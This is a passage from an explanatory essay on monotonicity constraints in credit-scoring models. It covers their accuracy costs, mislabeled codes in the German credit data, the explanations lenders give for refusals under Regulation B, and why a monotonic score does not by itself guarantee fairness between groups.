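Koklev leaves monotone neural networks to future work, and their results would probably differ from those for trees. Trees can fit diminishing returns because they build their curves from steps, but a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only curve upwards, so it would lose additional accuracy. The figures for trees are therefore closer to the accuracy lost to the rule itself than to the accuracy lost by enforcing it with a badly chosen activation function.

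*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) provides some evidence from networks on two of the same datasets. Each input had its own network of two sigmoid units, and the penalty for reversals was increased until checks at evenly spaced points found none. On the Taiwanese data, the AUC was 79.2% with constraints and 78.9% without. On Give Me Some Credit, it was 80.0% in both cases. Leaving out the borrower's age to avoid discrimination had a larger effect, lowering an ordinary network's AUC from 81.1% to 80.0%.

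The difference on the Taiwanese data may come from the choice of constraints. Chen and Ye constrained only the six months of repayment history, whereas Koklev also constrained the credit limit, education and marital status. But Wang and Gupta's additive model, which constrained the same six months as Chen and Ye's, lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Each result comes from one split of the data, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy networks lose when constrained on these data.

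Companies constrain networks in practice. *Trusted AI*, from the American credit-score provider FICO, describes a method that gives every input and hidden unit a polarity of +1, −1 or 0. A connection between units of equal polarity must have a positive weight, and one between units of opposite polarity must have a negative weight. In FICO's example, a weight of −2.2 followed by one of −1.7 lets the score rise with the share of a balance that the borrower pays off. The training procedure re-estimates the hidden polarities after each step. FICO says that this guarantees the best-fitting model, but gradient descent cannot generally guarantee that, and FICO gives no accuracy figures.

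Tan argues that for many lenders, the useful comparison is between two monotone models rather than between constrained and unconstrained ones, because a lender that uses monotone boosting already has the monotonicity guarantee. In Tan's simulations, monotone boosted trees and strictly increasing networks performed about equally well in ordinary conditions. When exposures rose beyond the training range, the trees' scores stopped changing, while the network kept ranking borrowers.

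### Deliberately wrong directions

Koklev also reversed every constraint and retrained the XGBoost models, so that, for instance, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk. The average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%:

| Dataset | Intended directions | Reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
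| Polish bankruptcies | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |

Under a reversed constraint, the model can ignore missed payments rather than reward them, because the rule allows a flat response. The loss in accuracy therefore depends largely on how much that input contributed to the predictions. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the constraints covered late payments, debt and income, which left little else to predict with.

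Koklev takes the large losses as evidence that the intended directions are right. They support the directions as a set, but one wrong direction among nine could easily go unnoticed when all nine change together. The Taiwanese constraints contain some likely candidates:

- **Credit limit.** A higher limit may only raise the predicted risk. But banks tend to give higher limits to customers they trust, so the relation could well run the other way.
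- **Marital status.** The codes are 1 for married, 2 for single, 3 for divorced and 0 for others. Koklev's reason for the constraint is that single people and others default more often than married people, yet the constraint treats "others" as the safest group.
- **Education.** The codes 0, 4, 5 and 6 all mean "other", so the same vague category sits at both ends of the order.

One constraint on the Polish data requires the predicted risk never to fall as the ratio of long-term debt to equity rises. A company whose debts exceed its assets has negative equity, so its ratio is negative. The model therefore can't rate it as riskier than an otherwise identical company with no long-term debt. This may explain part of the accuracy lost on the Polish data.

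Test accuracy is least likely to reveal a wrong direction when data are scarce. On the German test set, even reversing the constraints caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. A lender with a small portfolio therefore has to work out the right directions by reasoning, because testing will not reveal mistakes.

### When the recorded relation turns back

Some relations in credit data change direction. Chen and Ye plotted the default rate of Taiwanese cardholders against how many months behind they were on payments. The rate rose up to three months and fell at four. They suggest that banks sell old debts to collection agencies, which press people to pay, and that customers with a record of default can't get new credit and so are missing from the data. The dataset can't be used to check either explanation. The fall could also be due to chance, since so few cardholders were that far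 behind.

Whether the constraint improves the predictions depends on what caused the drop. If it is due to chance, the constraint removes an error. If it happens because collection agencies get people to pay, the constraint makes the model less accurate for as long as the bank uses the agencies. Suppose 76% of 300 customers who are three months behind on payments default, and 68% of 75 customers who are four months behind do. The best fit in which risk never falls as customers get further behind gives both groups a risk of 74.4%, which overstates the second group's risk by more than six percentage points.

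A lender might still want the rule so that customers don't gain by falling further behind, but it should then defend the rule as a policy, not as a way to predict more accurately. Chen and Ye expect the rule to improve predictions for new customers, though their test data could not show this.

The constraint also did less than Chen and Ye wanted. Their monotone curve for the latest month rose up to two months overdue and was almost flat afterwards. They call this flattening undoubtedly incorrect, but the constraint allows it because the curve never falls.

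When the evidence suggests that an input's relation to default changes direction, the simplest option is to leave that input unconstrained. Koklev recommends this for age, whose relation to default is often U-shaped. Koklev also raises the option of constraining an input over only part of its range, but did not test it.

### Wrong labels in the German data

The correct direction for a constraint depends on what the data's codes mean, and the usual documentation of the German credit data is wrong about several of them. *South German Credit Data* (Grömping, 2019) sets out the errors. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts both the older and the corrected versions of the data, and describes the errors in the older one as severe. R Documentation's *German Credit Data* shows that an R package has adopted the corrections.

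The software company SAS and the University of Iowa both still publish the older code table. Fabris and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) that the dataset was the third most used in fairness research. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) uses it partly because of its "clear encoding".

For savings, the older table attaches the labels to the wrong codes:

| Code | Older label | Corrected label | Borrowers | Repaid as agreed |
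|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 100 DM | Unknown or no savings account | 603 | 64.0% |
| 2 | 100 to 500 DM | Under 100 DM | 103 | 67.0% |
| 3 | 500 to 1,000 DM | 100 to 500 DM | 63 | 82.5% |
| 4 | 1,000 DM or more | 500 to 1,000 DM | 48 | 87.5% |
| 5 | Unknown or no savings account | 1,000 DM or more | 183 | 82.5% |

A developer who trusts the older labels would reasonably move "unknown or no savings account" from the top of the order to the bottom. The 183 people in that category actually have the most savings, so this ranks them below everyone else. A developer who used the original code numbers without checking the labels would get the right order by luck. If the score can never fall along the wrong order, the best fit gives these 183 people a 68.2% chance of repaying, although 82.5% of them repaid. The constraint therefore lowers the scores of the people with the most savings, which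 it was supposed to prevent.

Even with correct labels, the category "unknown or no savings account" is hard to rank, because it covers both people with no savings, who belong at the bottom, and people who save at another bank, who could belong anywhere. The category has the lowest repayment rate of the five, so the bottom is a reasonable place for its average member but not for every member.

Credit history shows the effect of a reversed order. In the older table, code 0 means no credits taken or all paid back duly, and code 4 means a critical account. In the corrected table, code 0 means past delays in paying, and code 4 means that the borrower duly repaid all credits at this bank. In the data, 38% of the 40 borrowers with code 0 repaid, compared with 83% of the 293 with code 4. A constraint that follows the older labels would prevent the score from rising from code 0 to code 4. A model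 using only this input could then do no better than give every borrower the same score, regardless of credit history.

The instalment rate is the most deceptive case because the data seem to confirm the mistake. The corrected table shows that its values, 1 to 4, are codes for bands in descending order, from 35% or more of disposable income (code 1) to under 20% (code 4). The older table presents the values as percentages, so a higher number appears to mean a heavier burden. Cole and Williamson, like Koklev, allow higher numbers only to count against the borrower. Their models therefore cannot favour people with lighter instalments, which contradicts the reason Koklev gives for the rule.

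Koklev checked the directions against the training data, but this could not reveal the error because it tested only how default rates changed with the codes, not what the codes meant. Borrowers with code 4 defaulted more often than those with code 1 (33% against 25%), as the older label would suggest. One possible reason is that the bank granted heavy instalments only to people it considered safe.

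### Reasons for refusal

With the right labels, a monotone score makes it easier to explain a refusal. In the earlier two-unit network, the score rises up to €5,000 in savings and then falls. If the lender approves everyone with log-odds of at least 1.8, it approves applicants with between €4,500 and €6,000 and refuses those with less or more. Someone with €6,000 loses their approval by saving another €100. Someone with €8,000 who hears that the problem is their savings will naturally try to save more, which lowers their score further.

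If the score can never fall as savings rise, two things follow for any cut-off and any applicant:

- If a different amount of savings would turn a refusal into an approval, that amount must be higher. "Too little savings" is then a true description of the problem.
- If the lender approves an applicant, it would also approve the same applicant with more savings. Saving more cannot undo an approval.

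The constraint also makes it easy to tell people how much they would need in savings to be approved. As savings rise, the decision changes at most once, so a lender can find that point by repeatedly halving the range. For savings of up to €100,000, calculating 17 scores is enough to find it to the nearest euro. Without the constraint, the decision could change several times, and the search could miss some of those changes.

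The guarantee that higher savings never lower a score does not mean that extra savings will ever be enough for approval. The score may be flat above €5,000, or the loan may be too large for any amount of savings to make up for it. A lender that gives "too little savings" as a reason for refusal should first check that some realistic amount would change the decision.

The guarantee holds only if nothing else changes while the applicant saves. They may change jobs, miss a payment or borrow from relatives to raise their balance. The lender may also retrain its model, and the new version can score everybody lower even if both versions satisfy the rule, so an applicant who follows the advice to save more may be refused again.

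Advice can also fail when one action changes two inputs. Give Me Some Credit has separate counts for payments 30 to 59 days late and payments 60 to 89 days late. Chen and Ye's unconstrained additive model satisfied the rule for each count but gave more weight to the shorter delays. A customer already 30 days late could improve their score by waiting another month, because this would move the payment from one count to the other. Chen and Ye prevented this by adding a constraint that compares the two inputs.

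Finally, even if more savings would have raised an applicant's score, that does not mean saving more would make the applicant more likely to repay.

### What the law asks for

US law does not require credit scores to be monotonic, but under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Under the version of the regulation in force in 2025, saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. Chen and Ye cite a 2022 statement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that lenders using machine learning must also give such explanations.

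The official commentary on Regulation B, also as of 2025, does not require the notice to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". It could therefore give "savings" as a reason for refusing the applicant with €8,000, who would almost certainly misread this as meaning that the savings were too low. Monotonicity goes further than the duty to name the factor, because it makes that reading correct.

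Another part of Regulation B looks more like a monotonicity constraint. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, meaning someone aged 62 or over. The 2025 text explains that their age must count at least as favourably as the most favoured age below 62. (It must also count no less favourably than the lender's own experience warrants.) In a scorecard that gives points for age, this means

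points(a) ≥ points(b) for every a ≥ 62 and every b < 62.

A scorecard that gives 20 points at age 30, 35 at 50 and 30 at 70 breaks this rule. One that gives 35 points at 50, 40 at 65 and 37 at 80 satisfies it, even though the points fall between 65 and 80. Making the score non-decreasing in age would also satisfy the rule, but it would forbid scoring a 40-year-old below an otherwise identical 30-year-old, which the rule allows. Nothing stops a network from breaking the rule if age is an unconstrained input.

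Koklev notes that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A monotone score helps a lender provide this, but a lender can also explain a score that is not monotone.

Chen and Ye write that regulators will hardly accept a model without monotonicity, however accurate it is. They are judging what supervisors expect and cite no rule that requires monotonicity. Tan states that monotonicity in every raw input is not a regulatory mandate. Lenders usually fix the direction of effect only for the summary figures that enter a scorecard, such as the average card balance over a year.

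## What a monotonic score can still get wrong

Some people will lose points by moving money into savings even if a lender codes every input correctly, fixes the direction of each input's effect and satisfies the monotonicity rule for every possible applicant. The rule compares two applicants who differ in one input, but real decisions usually change several inputs at once.

### Moving money between accounts

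In Cole and Williamson's rules for German borrowers, the current account balance and the savings balance may both only help. Let c and s be the two balances in thousands of euros, and suppose the log-odds of repayment include

0.5 · c + 0.2 · s.

Both weights are positive, so the rule holds. But an applicant who moves €1,000 from the current account to savings lowers their log-odds of repayment by 0.3 (−0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3). If their log-odds started at 2, the predicted chance of repayment drops from 88% to 85%, although the applicant is no poorer. Someone who moves €1,000 and also saves another €1,000 still lowers their log-odds by 0.1. It takes €2,500 of added savings to make up for each €1,000 that leaves the current account.

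The lender can reply that the guarantee applies only when all else is equal, which is not the case here. It can also defend the weights, because money in a current account is immediately available to pay an instalment. But an applicant who has heard that savings can only help would reasonably feel misled.

The remedy depends on what the lender wants to promise. If a transfer in either direction should never lower the score, the slopes in c and s must be equal everywhere. The score then depends only on the total, so the network should take c + s as its single input. If only transfers into savings should never lower the score, the network can take s and c + s as its two inputs, both with positive weights. A transfer into savings then raises the first input and leaves the second unchanged.

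### One fact in several inputs

The same problem arises when a single fact feeds several inputs. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* points out that many figures that lenders compute from payment histories, such as changes in a balance, are not monotone in the balances themselves. Suppose a lender scores applicants on their savings and on how much those savings grew over the past year:

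0.2 · (savings now) + 0.3 · (savings now − savings a year ago).

The model is constrained so that raising either input never lowers the score, yet each €1,000 the applicant already had a year ago lowers the log-odds by 0.3. Someone who has kept €8,000 for years gets 1.6, while someone who went from nothing to €8,000 within the past year gets 4.0.

Tan rules this out by requiring the score to be monotone in every month's raw figure, so that a lender explaining a refusal can be sure in which direction each figure counted. As Tan acknowledges, this removes trends and changes from the score even where they help to predict default. A lender that keeps them should at least check how the score responds to the underlying amounts as well as to the figures computed from them.

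### Ordering inputs against each other

Some changes move one unit from a less serious input to a more serious one, as when a payment that is 30 days late becomes 60 days late. Pairwise monotonicity covers such cases. Let f be the predicted risk of default, β the more serious input and γ the less serious one. In the definition that Chen and Ye use,

f(β, γ + c) ≤ f(β + c, γ) for every c > 0,

with all other inputs fixed. In the weak form, this has to hold only when β and γ start out equal. In the strong form, it has to hold from every starting point. Both forms also require the risk never to fall as either input rises on its own.

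Chen and Ye think the weak form is right for comparing recent events with old ones, because a fifth recent late payment may count for less than a first old one. They want the strong form for severity. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) explains why with a credit example, in which an additional overdue payment is always more serious if it has been overdue for longer.

In the Give Me Some Credit data, the weak form did not fully remove the reward for paying later. An additive model that met only this form added these amounts to the log-odds of default:

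| Number of late payments | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90 or more days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Two | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Suppose a borrower has one payment in the 60–89 day group and one in the 90-day group, and is now 30 days late with a third. Paying now gives 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. Waiting another month puts the third payment in the 60–89 day group and gives 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so paying later makes the borrower look safer. The weak form allows this because the counts for the two shorter delays were unequal (0 and 1) before the third payment was counted.

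An additive model can rarely meet the strong form, because every step of the more serious curve would have to be at least as large as every step of the less serious one. If the more serious curve levels off anywhere, the less serious one has to be flat throughout. Chen and Ye therefore gave all three counts to one small network, where the effect of one count can depend on the others. With this network, paying now gives 3.1 and waiting gives 3.2. Its AUC was 80.2%, compared with 80.0% for the additive model, so the stronger rule did not reduce accuracy.

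The model no longer assigns a lower risk when a payment is later, but the risk it assigns is barely higher. The values that Chen and Ye print allow 12 comparisons between a payment 30–59 days late and the same payment 60–89 days late. The two risks are equal to one decimal place in ten of them and differ by 0.1 in the other two.

Chen and Ye relied on penalties, so they could not guarantee even this. Sign constraints can guarantee the strong form if the developer counts payments that are at least 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late. A payment that goes from 30 to 60 days late then stays in the first count and is added to the second. If a higher count can only raise the predicted risk, paying later can never lower it.

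Pairwise rules need inputs with a common unit, such as late payments or euros, so they cannot be used to compare €1,000 of savings with a year in a job. An applicant who leaves a long-held job for a better-paid one may gain savings, lose tenure and end up with a lower score. That seems acceptable, because the added savings favour a higher score and the lost tenure favours a lower one.

### Direction without size

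A score that ignores savings satisfies the rule, and so does one in which savings outweigh everything else. The choice between them matters a great deal to people who have had little chance to save.

In the United States, 61% of White adults, 38% of Black adults, 43% of Hispanic adults and 68% of Asian adults have enough savings to cover three months of expenses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*. The share also rises with family income, from 21% below $25,000 to 75% at $100,000 or more, so an input that seems to measure prudence partly measures income. The gap between White and Black adults has grown to 23 points from 18 in 2015, when the shares were 52% and 34%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report on the Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households*.

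Differences in total wealth are larger still. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) reports that median wealth in 2025 was $332,100 for White households, nine times the $36,800 for Black households. The Black median had fallen by 25% since 2022, while the medians for White, Hispanic and Asian households rose. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (Federal Reserve, 2026) shows that the median income of Black families also fell over roughly the same period, although the national median rose by 7%.

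These figures cover the whole population, not just loan applicants, and wealth includes homes as well as savings, but they still show how the weight on savings affects the gap between groups. Suppose a score adds w to the log-odds of everyone with three months of savings. If applicants resemble the population, White applicants get an average lead of 0.23 · w over Black applicants. The lead is 0.02 when w = 0.1 and 0.69 when w = 3, and the sign constraint allows both weights.

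Defenders of the constraint can fairly reply that it did not create this gap. Savers tend to repay more often, so an unconstrained network would usually reward savings too. Letting the score dip at a few arbitrary balances would not help people without savings. The objection applies to the weight on savings, or to using savings at all.

Tan also concedes in that reply that the constraint does not make a score fair between groups. "A monotonicity guarantee is not a fairness guarantee", Tan writes, because it fixes only the direction in which the score responds to an input. It does not ensure that the predicted probabilities are right for each group or that the lender's mistakes fall evenly across groups.

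Suppose, as an extreme case, that a lender approves only people with three months of savings, and that within each racial group savers are no more likely to repay than anyone else. Given the shares above, the lender refuses 39% of White applicants and 62% of Black applicants who would have repaid. Yet the score never falls as savings rise, and nobody has either kind of resentment that Cole and Williamson define.

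A monotonic score can still misestimate one group's risk, even if the model leaves out race. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) warns that checking only who gets a loan can miss such errors. Two models can have similar gaps in approval rates even if one of them makes its worst probability errors in a single group. If a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk approves 70% of each group but overstates one group's default risk by ten percentage points, members of that group pay too much interest.

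Developers can add a separate limit on group differences. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) fixes the signs of the weights in a credit scorecard and also requires

Σ (P₀(k) − P₁(k)) · log(P₀(k)/P₁(k)) ≤ ε.

P₀(k) and P₁(k) are the shares of two groups whose scores fall in band k, and ε is a limit that the developer chooses. The sum is zero when both groups have the same distribution of scores. For a score that depends only on whether someone has three months of savings, it is

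0.23 · log(0.61/0.38) − 0.23 · log(0.39/0.62) ≈ 0.22.

Every positive weight on savings gives this value because it sorts people into the same two bands. With ε set at 0.1, the score would pass the sign check but fail the group check. To pass both, the developer would have to drop savings or combine them with inputs that offset the difference.

### Who decides what counts as better

The two principles that Wang and Gupta defend can require opposite monotonic constraints on the same input. For income, "do not penalize good attributes" means that earning more must never lower the score, while "favor the less fortunate" means that earning less must never lower it. A score can satisfy both only by ignoring income. Repayment data cannot determine which principle should take precedence, because they show who repays, not who ought to have priority.

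The purpose of the decision often determines whether a higher income should raise or lower the score. A bank that lends its depositors' money has reason to reward a higher income, while a scholarship fund for poor students has reason to do the opposite. A public scheme that lends to people whom banks turn away has both reasons. It could use two scores, one that ranks applicants by need and another that predicts repayment, each with its own rule for income. The final decision would then not be monotonic in income, and the scheme should tell applicants that they can be turned away for earning too much or too little.

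Someone still has to choose whether each input should raise or lower the score. As an alternative to intuition, Cole and Williamson suggest, but did not test, asking "fair experts" which individuals should receive better outcomes and training the model to agree with their answers. They adapt the idea from researchers who proposed asking people how similar two individuals are to build the measure of similarity that individual fairness requires.

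A poll about whole applicants can produce answers that no score can satisfy. Take three applicants:

| | Savings | Years in job | Loan wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | €9,000 | 1 | €5,000 |
| Emil | €6,000 | 9 | €8,000 |
| Fay | €3,000 | 5 | €2,000 |

Suppose one panel member cares only about savings, another only about job tenure and the third only about keeping the loan small. Two of the three then prefer Dina to Emil, two prefer Emil to Fay, and two prefer Fay to Dina. No score can match all three majority preferences, because they form a cycle.

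Asking about one input at a time avoids such circles. Each member says whether a higher value should never lower the score, should never raise it, or may do either. The answers do not show how to trade savings against tenure, but a sign constraint could not express that anyway.

The result also depends on who sits on the panel. Bankers and people whom banks have refused would probably agree about savings, but they may well disagree about job tenure, because rewarding long tenure counts against anyone who has just changed jobs or returned from caring for a child. When a panel splits, the lender can leave the input unconstrained. The model then learns the direction from past records, including any bias they contain, so someone still has to check the resulting curve and take responsibility for it.

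Credit experts can help determine whether an input predicts repayment, but modelers have no special authority to decide whether it may count against a person. That decision seems to belong to those responsible for the score's purpose, such as a bank's management or the legislature behind a public scheme, after they hear from applicants. Publishing the direction assigned to each input would let people challenge those choices.

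### When the better attribute has the worse prospects

Even an order that everybody accepts can conflict with the evidence about who will succeed. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, define fairness by expected outcomes instead of attributes. Their standard, which later authors call meritocratic fairness, forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one, where "better" means a higher expected result. If p is an applicant's chance of selection and q their expected result, then for any two applicants

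p₁ > p₂ only if q₁ > q₂.

The two standards usually agree about savings, but they can disagree when the same attribute means different things in different groups. Joseph and colleagues mention admissions tests, which may predict less in a wealthy population that hires tutors than in a working-class population that does not. Suppose the chances of completing a degree are as follows:

| SAT score | Wealthy, tutored | Working-class, not tutored |
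|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 60% | 70% |
| 1,350 | 65% | 75% |
| 1,400 | 70% | 80% |

A working-class student with a score of 1,300 has better prospects than a wealthy student with 1,350, so meritocratic fairness forbids favouring the wealthy student. Monotonic fairness ignores which group a student belongs to, so it forbids favouring the student with 1,300. A college can obey both standards only by treating the two scores alike. The same argument applies to 1,350 and 1,400, so the college has to give students from both groups the same chance at all three scores.

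The conflict comes from the half of monotonic fairness that bars the score from using the group, not from the sign constraint. Within each column, prospects rise with the test score, so a network that took the group as an input could rank all six by their prospects and still never penalise a higher score. A college that thinks tutoring matters could ask about it directly, but it would then have to rely on honest answers.

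In other cases, better inputs remove the conflict. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. Suppose 90% of its graduates pass the bar exam, compared with 70% of graduates with a 2.7 from elsewhere and 75% of those with a 3.0. If half of all graduates with a 2.7 come from this university, the overall pass rate for a 2.7 is 80%, higher than for a 3.0. A model given only grades must either break the monotonicity rule or misjudge the two groups. If the university is also an input, the model can follow the rule without misjudging them, because among graduates of other universities those with a 3.0 pass more often than those with a 2.7.

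Some conflicts between fairness rules are about values, so no amount of information can resolve them. Chen and Zhang hold that an old late payment should never count for more than a recent one, even if the older one predicts default better in the data, because people deserve a chance to improve. A lender that follows this rule will sometimes favour an applicant who is less likely to repay, which meritocratic fairness forbids.

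Expected outcomes are hard to use as a standard because nobody knows them in advance. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) describes algorithms that favor one applicant over another only once there is enough evidence that the first is better. Until then, they have to treat both alike, which slows learning. Joseph and colleagues prove that when a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among k groups and knows nothing else about the applicants, the number of rounds needed to do reasonably well grows as k³ with the fairness rule and as k without it. Doubling the number of groups therefore multiplies the time by about eight instead of two. The fairness guarantee also holds only with high probability. A sign constraint, by contrast, holds from the first applicant and needs no estimate of anyone's prospects.

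Whether an outcome counts as good also depends on how far ahead one looks. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the original definition considers only the immediate result, while later versions compare long-term rewards. A small loan that helps someone build savings might look poor when judged by its immediate result but good when judged by its long-term reward.

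Joseph and colleagues state that their standard also lets a lender give fewer loans to a group that is less creditworthy on average. A lender that ranks applicants by their prospects of repaying, rather than by attributes such as savings, therefore still needs to check for gaps between groups.

### When the fairness claim holds

A lender can reasonably call the savings rule fair if lenders and applicants agree that higher savings should never lower a score. For ordinary loans, they probably do. They are less likely to accept the same rule for job tenure, and they would not accept it for income when the purpose is to help people in need.

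The recorded values also have to follow the agreed order. If the codes are wrong, a constraint with the correct sign penalises the people it should protect. When the score uses several figures that move together, the lender should also run ordinary changes through the whole system, such as a transfer between accounts or a payment made a month later, and look for drops in the score that it would not want to explain to a customer.

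Finally, the lender has to check for gaps between groups, which the constraint does not prevent. It should compare approval rates and the share of good borrowers it refuses across groups, and check predicted default rates against actual ones within each group. If the gaps are large, it can reduce the weight on savings or look for inputs that predict repayment but depend less on wealth. Both changes are compatible with the rule. Closing a gap may lower accuracy by more than the tiny amounts Koklev measured on large datasets, and the lender has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to give up.
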